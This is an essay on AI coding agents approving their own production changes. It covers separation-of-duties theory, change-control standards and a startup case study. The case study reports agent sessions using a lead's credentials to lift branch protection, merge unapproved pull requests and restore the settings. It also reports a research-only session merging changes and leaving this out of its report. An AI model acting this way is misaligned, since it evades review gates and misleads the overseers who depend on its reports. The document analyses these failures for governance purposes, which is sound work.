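# AI agents approving their own production changes: separation of duties, review gates and rollback

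## How a change reaches production and why a second party must agree

Change management is the set of procedures organisations follow when they alter software that people already depend on. Production means the live systems that real users and their data rely on. A change is any alteration to code, configuration, permissions, data structure or infrastructure that can affect a running service. Many organisations forbid anyone to put a change into production alone, so whoever proposes it must first get a second party to agree. Accountants and security engineers call this rule separation of duties. Under it, no single party may both propose and approve, or both approve and execute, a sensitive action.

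Until recently both parties were nearly always people. AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now write, review, approve, merge and deploy changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of one startup's development records, notes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports merging over 30,000 changes a day. GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, now lets its own AI reviewer's approvals count toward the number a merge requires. When the second party is an AI, perhaps the same one that wrote the change, the value of its agreement depends on why the rule requiring it was made and where that rule applies on the change's path to production.

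### From pull request to rollback

Suppose the page that lists a customer's past orders has become slow, and an engineer decides to add an index on the customer number to the orders table. An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table. The change is only one line long, but it needs some care because some databases, including PostgreSQL, block writes to a table while they build an ordinary index on it. Nobody notices this on a test copy with a thousand rows, but on a table with several hundred million rows, customers may be unable to place orders for many minutes.

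The author, a person or an agent, puts the line into a migration (a script that alters the database's structure) and opens a pull request. A pull request is a change submitted for checks and approval before it joins the shared code. It shows the diff (the lines that differ from the current version) and the name of the account that opened it.

An ordinary program runs the automated tests next, and it checks only what somebody has written a test for. Manji studied Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis startup where he is technical lead. Since October 2026, its required tests have included a "round trip" for database migrations. A round trip normally means applying the migration and then reversing it, so it would catch an index script that fails when applied or reversed. It would miss the blocked table unless the test database were about as large as the real one.

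Approval is the first step at which someone other than the author has to agree. Platforms enforce it with a review gate, which blocks a change until it meets stated conditions. On GitHub, the gate is branch protection, a group of settings that block merges into a chosen branch of the code unless its rules are satisfied. Bashi AI's settings required a passing test run and one approval from an account other than the author's. They also cancelled existing approvals whenever the author pushed new commits, which prevented an author from getting approval for one version and merging another.

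The merge then adds the change to the shared code. A person can do this with a click, but at Bashi AI a script did most of the merging. The script took a list of pull requests one at a time, confirmed that each was open and approved, brought it up to date with the main branch, waited for the tests to pass again, and merged exactly the version that had passed. Any push to the company's production branch then automatically deployed the merged version, copying it onto the live servers. Nobody decides anything at that step, so the company applied the same approval rule to the production branch as to the main branch.

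Larger services often insert a canary release between deployment and full exposure. They send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one before going further. This method suits the index poorly because application servers usually share one database, so the index affects every user at once even if only one server in a hundred runs the new code. Whatever the method, an evaluator has to judge whether the change has caused a regression, meaning worse behaviour or performance. The evaluator may be a fixed rule, a program, a person or an AI. If it finds a regression, the usual remedy is rollback, which returns the system to its earlier version or state. Dropping an index loses no customer data, so this change is easier to reverse than many.

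Agents took part in nearly all of the earlier steps at Bashi AI. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some wrote changes, one reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. The sessions had no GitHub identities of their own and all used his account. Of the 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, Manji associates 657, or 84%, with agents, some from explicit markers and the rest by inference. From 28 September, when the team began working under its approval rule, his account approved 86 pull requests, excluding those from an automated dependency updater, and agent sessions submitted all of those approvals. His account also made 317 merges in that period. Sessions issued the command for 262 of them and had set up automatic merging for another 24.

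This evidence comes from one company with three engineers, and Manji, whose account is in question, did the counting. He matched GitHub's records against saved transcripts of the agent sessions, then checked a random 15 of the approval matches by hand and found all 15 correct. He acknowledges that a match shows only that an agent issued the command. Some approvals relayed his own decisions and others he left to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which.

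GitHub has no field for who made the decision either. One fairly typical pull request in the study had 922 changed lines, and Manji's account merged it 0.7 minutes after the tests passed on the approved version. For such a change, GitHub stores the author's account, the approving account, the approved version, the test result and the time of the merge.

### Two keys

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust, where feasible, than one that opens with a single key. The organisation can keep the keys apart and make different holders responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit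 boxes and a weapons system that fires a nuclear missile only if two people both give the correct command. They credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applies to computers.

The original principle lets distinct "programs, organizations, or individuals" hold the two keys, so a program can hold one. But it does require that no single accident, deception or act of treachery be enough to turn both. If one misleading comment in the code can fool both the author and the approver, the second key adds little protection against that comment.

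Their glossary also defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which makes it the unit of accountability. On GitHub the principal is the account. Branch protection compares accounts, so it can establish that two of them took part in a change. GitHub cannot check whether two people, or two separate judgements, were behind those accounts.

The accountants' version of the rule entered computer security in 1987, through a paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military security concentrated on keeping secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses had a different need, to protect their records against fraud and error, and that this required its own mechanisms. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting that researchers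 held that October in direct response to the paper.

The Clark-Wilson model has two main parts. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which users change records only through approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. The second is separation of duty, which addresses whether the records match the world, since the programs cannot settle that. Nash and Poland explain the reasoning in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990). A computer usually cannot verify directly that the goods on an invoice exist, so the firm splits the operation into parts and has a different person carry out each one. A false invoice then requires accomplices. To enforce this, the system keeps a list of triples (a user, a program, and the data items that the program may touch on that user's behalf) and runs only what the list covers.

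The diff for the index doesn't show the size of the live table or the hour when most orders arrive. A second party who knows these facts adds information that rereading the same line would not. Both engineers Manji surveyed said much the same, that review had mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff.

Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, say that separation of duties should make fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion, a formulation auditors still use. To make collusion unlikely, they advise organisations to choose people with different skills or divergent interests. The formulation seems right for fraud but too strong for errors, since two people can overlook the same blocked table without colluding. For preventing mistakes, the advice about different skills is probably more useful than the advice about divergent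 interests.

### Static and dynamic separation

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper treated separation as a matter of fixed assignments: each user may run only certain sets of programs. This is the static form, in which one party never holds both roles. In a software team it would mean that some people write changes and other people approve them, and nobody crosses over. If P is the set of parties who may propose changes and A the set who may approve them, static separation requires that the two sets have no member in common:

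P ∩ A = ∅

Nash and Poland objected that working offices do not run like this. They describe a purchasing department in which someone enters each invoice, someone verifies that the goods came and the price is right, and someone authorises payment. Clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors nominally take one step each. But a purchasing officer with nothing to do will help enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. An officer still never verifies an invoice that he entered himself. So they proposed a looser rule, under which a user may perform a transaction on an item if the user has authority for that type of transaction and has performed no other transaction on that item.

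Theirs is a version of the dynamic form: a party may hold both roles, but not on the same change. For every change c,

proposer(c) ≠ approver(c)

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, reached the same rule from an example about cheques. One clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Either clerk may do the other's job on another voucher. Sandhu also wanted supervisors to be able to stand in for absent clerks, as they do in practice. He warned that this would be extremely dangerous in a system that enforced only static separation of duties, because a supervisor could then prepare and approve the same voucher.

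Bashi AI's gate uses dynamic separation of duties. Its engineers both write and review code, and the rule bars them only from giving the required approval on their own pull requests. Assigning writing and reviewing to different people would hardly be practical for a team of three.

Dynamic separation is the looser rule, but it is harder to enforce. An organisation can check static separation once, when it assigns roles, but it must check dynamic separation for every item, against a record of who has already handled it. Nash and Poland proposed a label on each item with a space for the name of whoever performs each type of transaction. The system refuses any user whose name already appears in another space. Sandhu similarly stored the voucher's history with the voucher. A pull request also records who has handled it, in its author field and list of reviews. All three schemes depend on the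 recorded names being true, and Sandhu called the correct recording of user identities a critical facility that commercial systems of his day lacked.

Both papers also consider what happens when the only person available to approve an item is the one who prepared it, as during a lunch break. Nash and Poland predicted that staff would resort to borrowing each other's passwords if the system didn't allow for this. Their remedy was to let a second person redo the first step and take responsibility for it, which frees the original person to approve. Sandhu also allowed the system to change the recorded name without anyone redoing the work. That is convenient, but the person now on record may only have agreed to be named.

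"Dynamic" has a second meaning in this literature. Ferraiolo and colleagues were standardising role-based access control, which gives people permissions through their job roles. They define static and dynamic separation using a set of roles and a number n of at least two. Static separation holds if no user has n or more roles from the set, and dynamic separation holds if no user has n or more of them active in the same session. An engineer could therefore log in as an author, propose the index, log out, then log in as an approver and approve it without breaking the dynamic rule. Nash and Poland's per-change rule would forbid this, so it is the one that matters for approving changes.

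None of these papers is about AI agents, but two come close. Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being and noted that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", which they left out for simplicity. Sandhu considered programs that make the approval decision themselves. Some had argued that splitting the work then has no further benefit, and that a single program could prepare, approve and issue, provided its programmer did not also use it in production. Sandhu still wanted three separate programs, and he applied the separation to the people who write, maintain and install them, so that no one programmer could modify all three. On this view, an automated approver is acceptable if the party whose work it checks cannot alter it.

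### What the standards and laws require

How much of this an organisation must do depends on which rules apply to it, and those rules differ more than their shared terms suggest.

The loosest of the widely used requirements is CC8.1, a criterion in SOC 2, a type of audit that software companies undergo so that customers can trust them with data. As Manji paraphrases it, CC8.1 asks an organisation for a controlled process that covers the authorisation, testing, approval and implementation of its changes. The criterion leaves open whether a second person has to review each one, but Bashi AI, which was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, committed itself to a second reviewer by choosing approval by a non-author as its evidence. It then had to be ready for an auditor to pick any change and ask who approved it, whether the tests ran first, and whether anything had reached production by another route.

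The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems that private firms also use. Its control CM-5, *Access Restrictions for Change*, requires organisations to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who can access a system to change it. NIST's discussion of the control limits that access to qualified and authorised individuals. One authorised individual is enough to satisfy CM-5, so it too amounts to a controlled process.

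NIST's control AC-5, *Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access rights that support the separation. It therefore requires two parties only for the duties the organisation lists, which need not include writing and approving code. The control's discussion section describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", which leaves some room for a role that no human fills. It also recommends that staff who administer access controls should not administer audit functions. At Bashi AI, Manji's account could approve and merge changes and edit the branch protection settings, so any agent session using it could do all three. NIST includes CM-5 in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but AC-5 only in the moderate and high baselines.

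The catalogue includes a true two-person rule as an add-on to CM-5. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* describes "dual authorization", under which two qualified individuals must approve and implement any change to the components an organisation selects. Both must be able to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and both are accountable for it. It also suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST's *SP 800 53B derived OSCAL*, the table that assigns controls to three baselines, does not assign the rule's more general counterpart, AC-3(2), to any of them.

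The August 2025 minor release of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) did not change the requirements of AC-5 and CM-5. According to the planning note, it added three items and revised one existing control, SI-07(12).

European financial firms face a firmer rule under Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The article covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters, however small. Firms must have mechanisms to ensure that the functions that approve changes are independent of those that request and implement them. According to the regulation's preamble, this is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that changes are evaluated objectively. Firms must also identify fall-back procedures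 in advance, including who is responsible for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one. In an emergency, a firm may implement a change first and assess and approve it afterwards.

Article 17 requires two parties, which it describes as functions rather than people. This is stricter than a rule about individuals in that two engineers on the same team who approve each other's pull requests satisfy dynamic separation, but a supervisor could reasonably ask whether their approvals come from an independent function. It is also more open, because the article does not state that a human must perform the approving function. Articles 20 and 21 partly close this gap. Each staff member must have a unique identity tied to a unique account, firms must limit shared accounts as far as possible, and users must be identifiable at all times for the actions they perform. An agent that approves changes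 through an engineer's login is hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774*, from May 2025, corrects a provision on keeping evidence of incidents and does not change Article 17. Certain smaller firms fall under a simplified regime, where Article 38 applies instead. Article 38, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, requires a documented procedure for managing all changes, so it is closer to CC8.1 than to Article 17.

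SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework that grades how well a software producer protects its code from tampering. It is the most explicit of the group on this point. At the highest level for source code in version 1.2, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in, and the framework defines a trusted person as a human. The pair may be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. So an agent may write the index, but two humans must review it. A producer can instead claim a lower level, which does not include this rule.

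### Review boards

In some organisations, the second party is a committee, called a review board or change advisory board, that approves or rejects changes proposed by others. Its members typically include the operations staff who keep the service running, the security team, the owners of neighbouring systems and sometimes a business representative. Anyone who wants to make a change files a request that describes the change's purpose, expected effect and timing, and how to reverse it. Article 17 requires financial firms to document much the same information, whether or not they have a board.

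The board usually meets on a fixed schedule. It considers each request alongside the others due in the same period, since changes that are harmless separately can conflict, and then approves, rejects or postpones it. Most boards approve routine types of change in advance, so those requests go through without discussion, and keep a smaller group on call for emergencies.

Adding an index to a small table would probably count as routine. Adding one to the orders table of a busy shop might go before the full board. The member from sales could point out that a promotion starts that evening, and the board might then approve the change for three o'clock on Sunday morning. An engineer or a deployment program, not the board, then carries it out.

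## When an agent counts as approving its own change

A review board can ask whose idea a named request was, but GitHub's gate can only compare two account names. When agents work through people's accounts, one party may make every judgement under two names, or two parties may judge the change separately under the same name. An approval should therefore count as self-approval if it adds no decision independent of whoever proposed the change, whatever account it comes from.

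### Who clicked and who decided

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, separate the executor of a merge, the account that carries it out, from the decision-maker, who judged that it should happen. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, most of them from the middle of 2025. Automated accounts carried out 54 merges. In 33 of these, a human had completed a review first, so the bot was only the executor. The other 21 had no recorded review. The log does not show whether a team had set up automatic merging or an agent had acted on its own judgement, so Chung and Hassan treat those 21, or 0.07% of the sample, as an upper bound on autonomous merging.

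The bound seems to hold only for accounts that look automated. Chung and Hassan classed an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its login contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and they classed every other account as human. An agent that merges through an engineer's login therefore counts as human. At Bashi AI, agent sessions issued 262 merges through the technical lead's account, and all of them would have been counted as human unless his login contains one of those words.

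The exact definition needs two sets. Let P(c) be the parties who proposed change c, meaning whoever wrote it and whoever asked for it. Let D(c) be the parties who decided to accept it, where deciding means judging the version that will merge while free to refuse it. An approval of c is a self-approval if nobody outside P(c) decided:

D(c) ⊆ P(c)

This covers an approval given without anyone deciding on it, since D(c) is then empty. Branch protection instead tests whether the author's and approver's accounts are different, so a change can pass either test and fail the other.

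### Six hard cases

Suppose one agent session writes a migration that adds an index to the orders table, opens the pull request from one engineer's account, and approves it from another. GitHub records two names, so the pull request passes the review gate, but this is self-approval by any definition. A team is right to ask the session to reread its own diff, and it may well catch a mistake that way. But if the session wrote the migration on the false assumption that the orders table is small, it will probably make the same assumption when it reviews the change.

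Public data give only a rough idea of how often the same party submits and approves a change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that, among merged pull requests, submitters merged 78% of agent pull requests themselves, compared with 58% of human ones. But merging is not the same as approving, and some of those submitters may have merged after a colleague approved the change.

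Suppose two sessions share an account. One writes the migration, and the other starts fresh and reviews it. A gate that compares accounts rejects this approval, even if the reviewing session reached its own view. Under the definition, whether this counts as self-approval depends on who controls the reviewer. If the writing session also wrote the reviewer's instructions, it can put its own conclusion into them. If a person wrote both sets of instructions, that person can respond to a refusal by starting new reviewing sessions until one approves. Starting a session takes far less effort than asking a second colleague, so a refusal is an effective check only if the proposer cannot keep trying new reviewers.

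Giving the two agents separate accounts, instructions and people in charge removes that problem, but both may still run on the same model. The reviewer agent did not write the change and can refuse it, so there is formally a second decision. How independent that decision is depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes, which has to be measured.

GitHub already sells both an AI that writes pull requests, Copilot cloud agent, and an AI that reviews them, Copilot code review. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot code review could handle automatically requested reviews of the cloud agent's pull requests. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026), published five days later, describes a feature that lets an administrator make the reviewer's approvals count. Neither announcement makes clear whether such an approval counts on a pull request that Copilot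 wrote, but GitHub's documentation of the cloud agent's risks requires a human to review and merge those pull requests.

Reviews by agents alone are common on public repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among pull requests with any recorded review, agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of those written by agents and 52.9% of those written by humans. These figures do not measure approvals, because a review can consist only of comments.

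An engineer who asks an agent for the index and then reviews the result is harder to classify. She did not write the line, and she can read it critically and reject it. But she chose what to build. If she forgot that building an ordinary index blocks writes, the agent may well deliver the ordinary index she asked for, and she will find that the diff matches her request. Her review can catch errors in how the agent carried out the request, but it is less likely to catch her own mistakes in the request.

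GitHub treats a person who asks Copilot for a pull request as a proposer of the change. If the repository requires approvals, her approval does not count toward the required number and another reviewer has to approve the pull request, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. She may still submit her approval, according to a fuller wording of the rule from GitHub. In the 2025 preview, she could not approve the pull request at all if she had started the work by assigning an issue to Copilot, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

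GitHub says the rule is meant to keep the usual approval controls intact. Without it, an engineer could have Copilot write any change and then give the only approval a one-approval gate requires. GitHub applies the same reasoning to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone requesting the particular task. It attributes the resulting pull request to the automation's creator, who cannot approve it.

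GitHub's rule covers whoever asked Copilot for the pull request. A reviewer who later asks Copilot to change it becomes a co-author of the new commits, but the rule's wording does not bar her from approving the pull request. That is probably tolerable if she only asked for a clearer variable name, but if she had Copilot rewrite the migration, she is reviewing her own idea.

Researchers have to make the same choice when they count reviews. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests in their sample were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent pull requests therefore get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. GitHub's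 rule supports counting the developer as the author, and so does the definition, because P(c) includes whoever asks for a change.

In the fifth case, a person decides to approve the change and the agent only submits the approval. For example, a technical lead reads the migration, asks how big the live table is, and tells an agent session to submit his approval. This is not self-approval, because someone outside P(c) judged the change and could have refused it. But it is hard to prove afterwards, because a GitHub approval shows which account submitted it and not who made the decision. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that possession of a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorised a particular action. *SARC* (2026) proposes that every entry in an agent system's log identify who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with what tool and under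 whose authority.

A relayed decision also covers only what the person decided. If the lead read Monday's version and the session approves Tuesday's, nobody has judged Tuesday's version. If he told the session to approve whatever passes the tests, he has set a policy without deciding on this migration. A review board does something similar when it approves routine changes in advance, but it openly exempts that whole class of change from separate decisions.

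Finally, an agent may hold credentials that let it change the review gate's settings. As long as it leaves them alone, other people's approvals are still real decisions, and the changes they approve are not self-approved. But the agent could override a refusal by changing the settings. If it lowers the required number of approvals to zero, merges its own change and then restores the setting, it has accepted its own work without submitting an approval. A search of the records for suspicious approvals would therefore miss it.

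### The test at Bashi AI

Several of these cases occurred at Bashi AI within about a month. Manji wanted to know which of the company's merges were supported by valid evidence, and whether that evidence could establish who had decided. Of the 786 merged pull requests, he set aside 63 from the automated dependency updater and applied one test to the rest.

Let h be the last commit on a pull request and t the time of its merge. The approval was valid if an account other than the author's submitted it before t, if it named h, and if nobody had dismissed it and the reviewer had not replaced it with a later review. For the tests, Manji took the latest run of the required check on h that had started before t, and counted it as valid if it had also finished before t and succeeded. A merge m passed if both conditions held:

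gate(m) = approved(h, t) ∧ checked(h, t)

In Bashi AI's configuration, GitHub enforces both conditions on a protected branch, so changes merged there should pass the check. Manji recomputed the result from the stored records because that calculation does not rely on enforcement, so it also catches merges made while enforcement was off or into branches it never covered.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Passed the test |
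|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

During the setup period, administrators could merge without approval, and they usually did. Tests had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no prior approval from anyone other than the author, and another 22 were approved only in an earlier version. Enforcement stayed on from 3 October, and every merge into main after that passed the required checks.

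Manji then looked at which account's approval each of those 263 merges relied on. For 192 it was an engineer's account, and sessions on the technical lead's account had opened 185 of those pull requests. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and according to the transcripts, an agent session submitted all of those approvals. The engineers' accounts had opened all 71 pull requests, and 57 carried markers showing that an agent had also worked on the code. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

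A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted the 71 approvals, about two thirds of them through a script that approved only if every check on the exact version had passed. Some of the approvals relayed Manji's own decision, and he left others to sessions told to look for faults. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell who decided each one.

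These approvals also differ from the plainest kind of self-approval, because the proposal came from an engineer's side and the approval from the lead's. When Manji made the decision, the session relayed an ordinary second opinion. When he left the decision to the session, one Claude Code session was often judging another's work, and the value of its approval depends on how much the two sessions' errors overlap. In both cases, GitHub recorded one colleague approving another's change.

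### Where the gate did not reach

Sessions used the lead's credentials to change branch protection. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests as administrators before restoring the rule. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the number ten seconds later.

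From 30 September, the team was working through a security problem under a recorded emergency change, and the merge script turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. During the whole transition period, 17 merges into protected branches broke the company's own rule. Thirteen were approved afterwards, and the other four never were. Every protection change that Manji found in the transcripts was issued by an agent session, although the transcripts would not show changes made in GitHub's web interface. As with the approvals, the transcripts do not establish who wanted these changes.

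On 1 October, branch protection was off, so the merge script was the only check left. After someone or something re-ran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the latest commit. As a result, it merged four pull requests, and the change log recorded all four as passing. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the practical harm may have been small. The team changed the script to read the named check, and branch protection provided a second, independent check once it was back on.

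The fastest episode took place on branches that the gate did not cover. Agent sessions had restyled the product's front end in a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. Only the bottom one targeted main. An engineer approved all eight on 14 October between 17:05 and 17:15 UTC. A minute later, the session in charge of merging ran a single command that merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds.

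Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it. When the command reached that pull request, its approval was for an older version, and the tests on the new version had not started. Six of the seven merges were made in that state. Their tests started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all six passed.

The seven fast merges broke no rule, because the company had chosen to check only the combined change when it reached main. That change came to 1,325 changed lines across 56 files, and the gate worked as intended. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new version, the tests passed, and the merge followed. It is unclear whether the engineer reviewed the combined change as closely as the eight separate approvals suggest the parts were reviewed. All seven fast merges also appear in the history under the technical lead's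 name, although a session planned and ran them.

Written instructions did little to make up for these gaps. On 19 August, a session whose brief limited it to research merged two pull requests and replaced a third with a new one. The session's report omitted this, and Manji found out from a routine query. He responded to mistakes of this kind by adding standing corrections to files that later sessions read. Of 45 corrections from 21 September to 8 October, 3 were enforced by a mechanism, 7 were partly enforced, and 35 existed only as instructions. A model helped with that classification and no second person checked it, but even a sizeable error would leave most of the corrections without enforcement.

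Manji thinks all of these failures predate agents. People had long shared passwords and written careless merge scripts. On his account, agents triggered the same weaknesses far more often, and each time a person was named in the record.

### What the two engineers reported

After the rule applied to everyone, 259 of the 360 approvals that remained at the end of the study came from the engineers' accounts. Transcripts from the engineers' own machines were not available, so on 18 October Manji asked his two colleagues, whom he calls E1 and E2, how they reviewed.

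When asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1's review agents "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review". E1 then checked their findings and the text, and decided whether to post the review. So agents contributed to some of the engineers' approvals too, but here a person reported making the decision. Under the definition, that is enough for the approval to count as the person's, although someone who starts from an agent's list of problems may well miss whatever the agent missed.

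Neither engineer was confident they could tell whether a person or an agent had prepared a given pull request (E1 rated this 2 and E2 rated it 3). E1 added that knowing would not change the review, because the useful part was testing the findings against real data. In one pull request from just after the study's cutoff, a new test passed in the official run but failed three of the five times E1 ran it. E1 called the official result "green by luck", and the author's side fixed the problem before the merge.

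In the other example, on 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix. E1's decisions were real and independent, but the gate treated them as unconditional. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which does block a merge.

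Two people answered questions from the man they report to, which is thin evidence about reviewing in general. The rest of the study is also narrow, covering three people and one repository, with full enforcement for two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to write up, and used Claude for part of the analysis and drafting. Claude Code had deleted the transcripts from before 14 September. GitHub's audit log was not available on the company's plan, so the history of the protection settings relies partly on a change log that agents helped write. That log wrongly recorded four merges as passing.

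The count of 71 is more reliable than most of the evidence here, because Manji checked a sample of the underlying approval matches by hand and found no errors. Outsiders cannot repeat the count, though, because confidentiality and commercial constraints keep Manji from releasing the transcripts. Three days after the cutoff, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identities before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals to the auditor.

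## Why self-approval defeats the purpose of a review board

Agent sessions submitted the only valid approval for 71 of Bashi AI's merges. The company's loss depends on what the approvals were for, and organisations have wanted several different things from the people who approve changes.

Review boards get much of their form from ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that ITIL's procedures suited large, infrequent changes. Staff had to work out in advance which systems depended on one another, and managers had to be able to prove that they knew about a change before it went live. Some companies set up boards to separate duties or to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounts. Others did so because several deployments had failed, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.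 Forrester's *The New Change Management* lists coordination, risk reduction and an audit trail as the legitimate aims.

Together, these amount to five jobs: catching errors, checking for conflicts of interest, coordinating changes that would interfere with each other, assigning responsibility, and leaving a record. Not all five need an independent approver, so self-approval undermines some much more than others.

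### What is left of the five jobs

An agent that reviews its own change can still catch some of its errors. When it rereads a migration, it may well notice that it indexed the wrong column, but it probably won't notice that it was wrong about the size of the orders table.

Self-approval removes the check on conflicts of interest. An agent has no financial interest in a change, but it does have a task to finish, such as making the order page faster, and approving its own pull request is the quickest way to finish it. Self-approval also removes the check on the interests of whoever instructed the agent. For example, an engineer who wants to divert money could tell an agent to change the bank account from which a shop pays refunds, and he would need no accomplice if the agent could also approve the change.

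Coordination is different because it requires a view of everyone's changes rather than an independent judge. Suppose one agent adds an index on a column while another renames that column. Each change passes its own tests, but whichever merges second fails. A merge script that reruns the tests on top of the latest main branch, as Bashi AI's does, would probably catch this without an approver, but it wouldn't catch an index build that starts on the evening of a sales promotion.

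The problem grows with the number of agents. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for AWS's coding agent, Kiro. Engineers on her team use Kiro themselves, and each may have as many as 50 agents running at once. The agents plan, write, review and fix changes and open the pull requests. Without planning, Kam says, an agent produces something locally optimal that is "not great for everyone else". Her engineers therefore spend much of their time dividing up the work beforehand and writing down team conventions. So agents that approve their own changes can still work in a coordinated way, but only if somebody coordinates the work before they start.

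When an agent approves its own change, someone is responsible for the approval only in name. If a colleague approves a change, her manager can ask her why a month later, and can stop her approving changes if her answers are poor. An agent session has usually ended by then, and a later session can at best reconstruct its reasons from the transcript. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), a guide from a company whose platform competes with GitHub, states that the company's customers remain accountable for what enters their code, whether a person or an agent made the change. That seems right, but in practice the name on the approval belongs to the account's owner, who may not have decided anything.

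Of a review board's functions, record-keeping suffers least from self-approval. The platform still stores the version, the time and the test results, and Forrester argues that the logs of modern deployment tools serve the original purpose far more rigorously than manual paperwork could. According to GitLab, organisations also worry about telling which code an agent wrote and tracing it to the business requirement behind it. Self-approval needn't make either of these harder, but it makes the approval entry misleading, because colleagues and auditors take that entry to mean that a second party reviewed and agreed to the change.

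### The argument in premises

The general case against self-approval has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A gate protects production only if its approver can refuse a change, has grounds for judging it that the proposer lacked, and cannot be overruled by the proposer.
2. An agent that holds approval authority over its own work fails at least one of those conditions.
3. So the agent's approval adds a record but no protection.

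The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the conditions in the first one need some repair.

Refusal is the easiest to measure, and boards rarely refuse changes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, analysed more than a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected none all year. The firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8% compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA suggested that many boards play more of a "flight control" role than an assurance role.

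These figures don't show that the boards were useless. Major changes are more complicated and would probably fail more often under any procedure. An engineer who expects a board to ask how to reverse a change may also work that out beforehand, or drop the change, and neither counts as a rejection. A board can therefore protect a service while rejecting very few changes, as long as the people who submit them believe it might reject theirs. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents from changes, although it did not separate the effect of boards from the rest of those arrangements.

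An agent that approves its own work does not have to prepare for such a refusal. It could already drop a change by not opening the pull request, so the authority to approve gives it no new power to refuse.

The condition about grounds is too strict if "grounds" means facts, because a second reading sometimes catches a mistake even when the reader has no new facts. In Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline*, a developer's account of shipping code that agents wrote, a model wrote code that let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request. Another instance of the same model, working as a reviewer, caught the flaw before it reached production. The developer also had agents criticise a plan before any coding began. Their first pass found eight problems, and a second pass that started afresh found four more.

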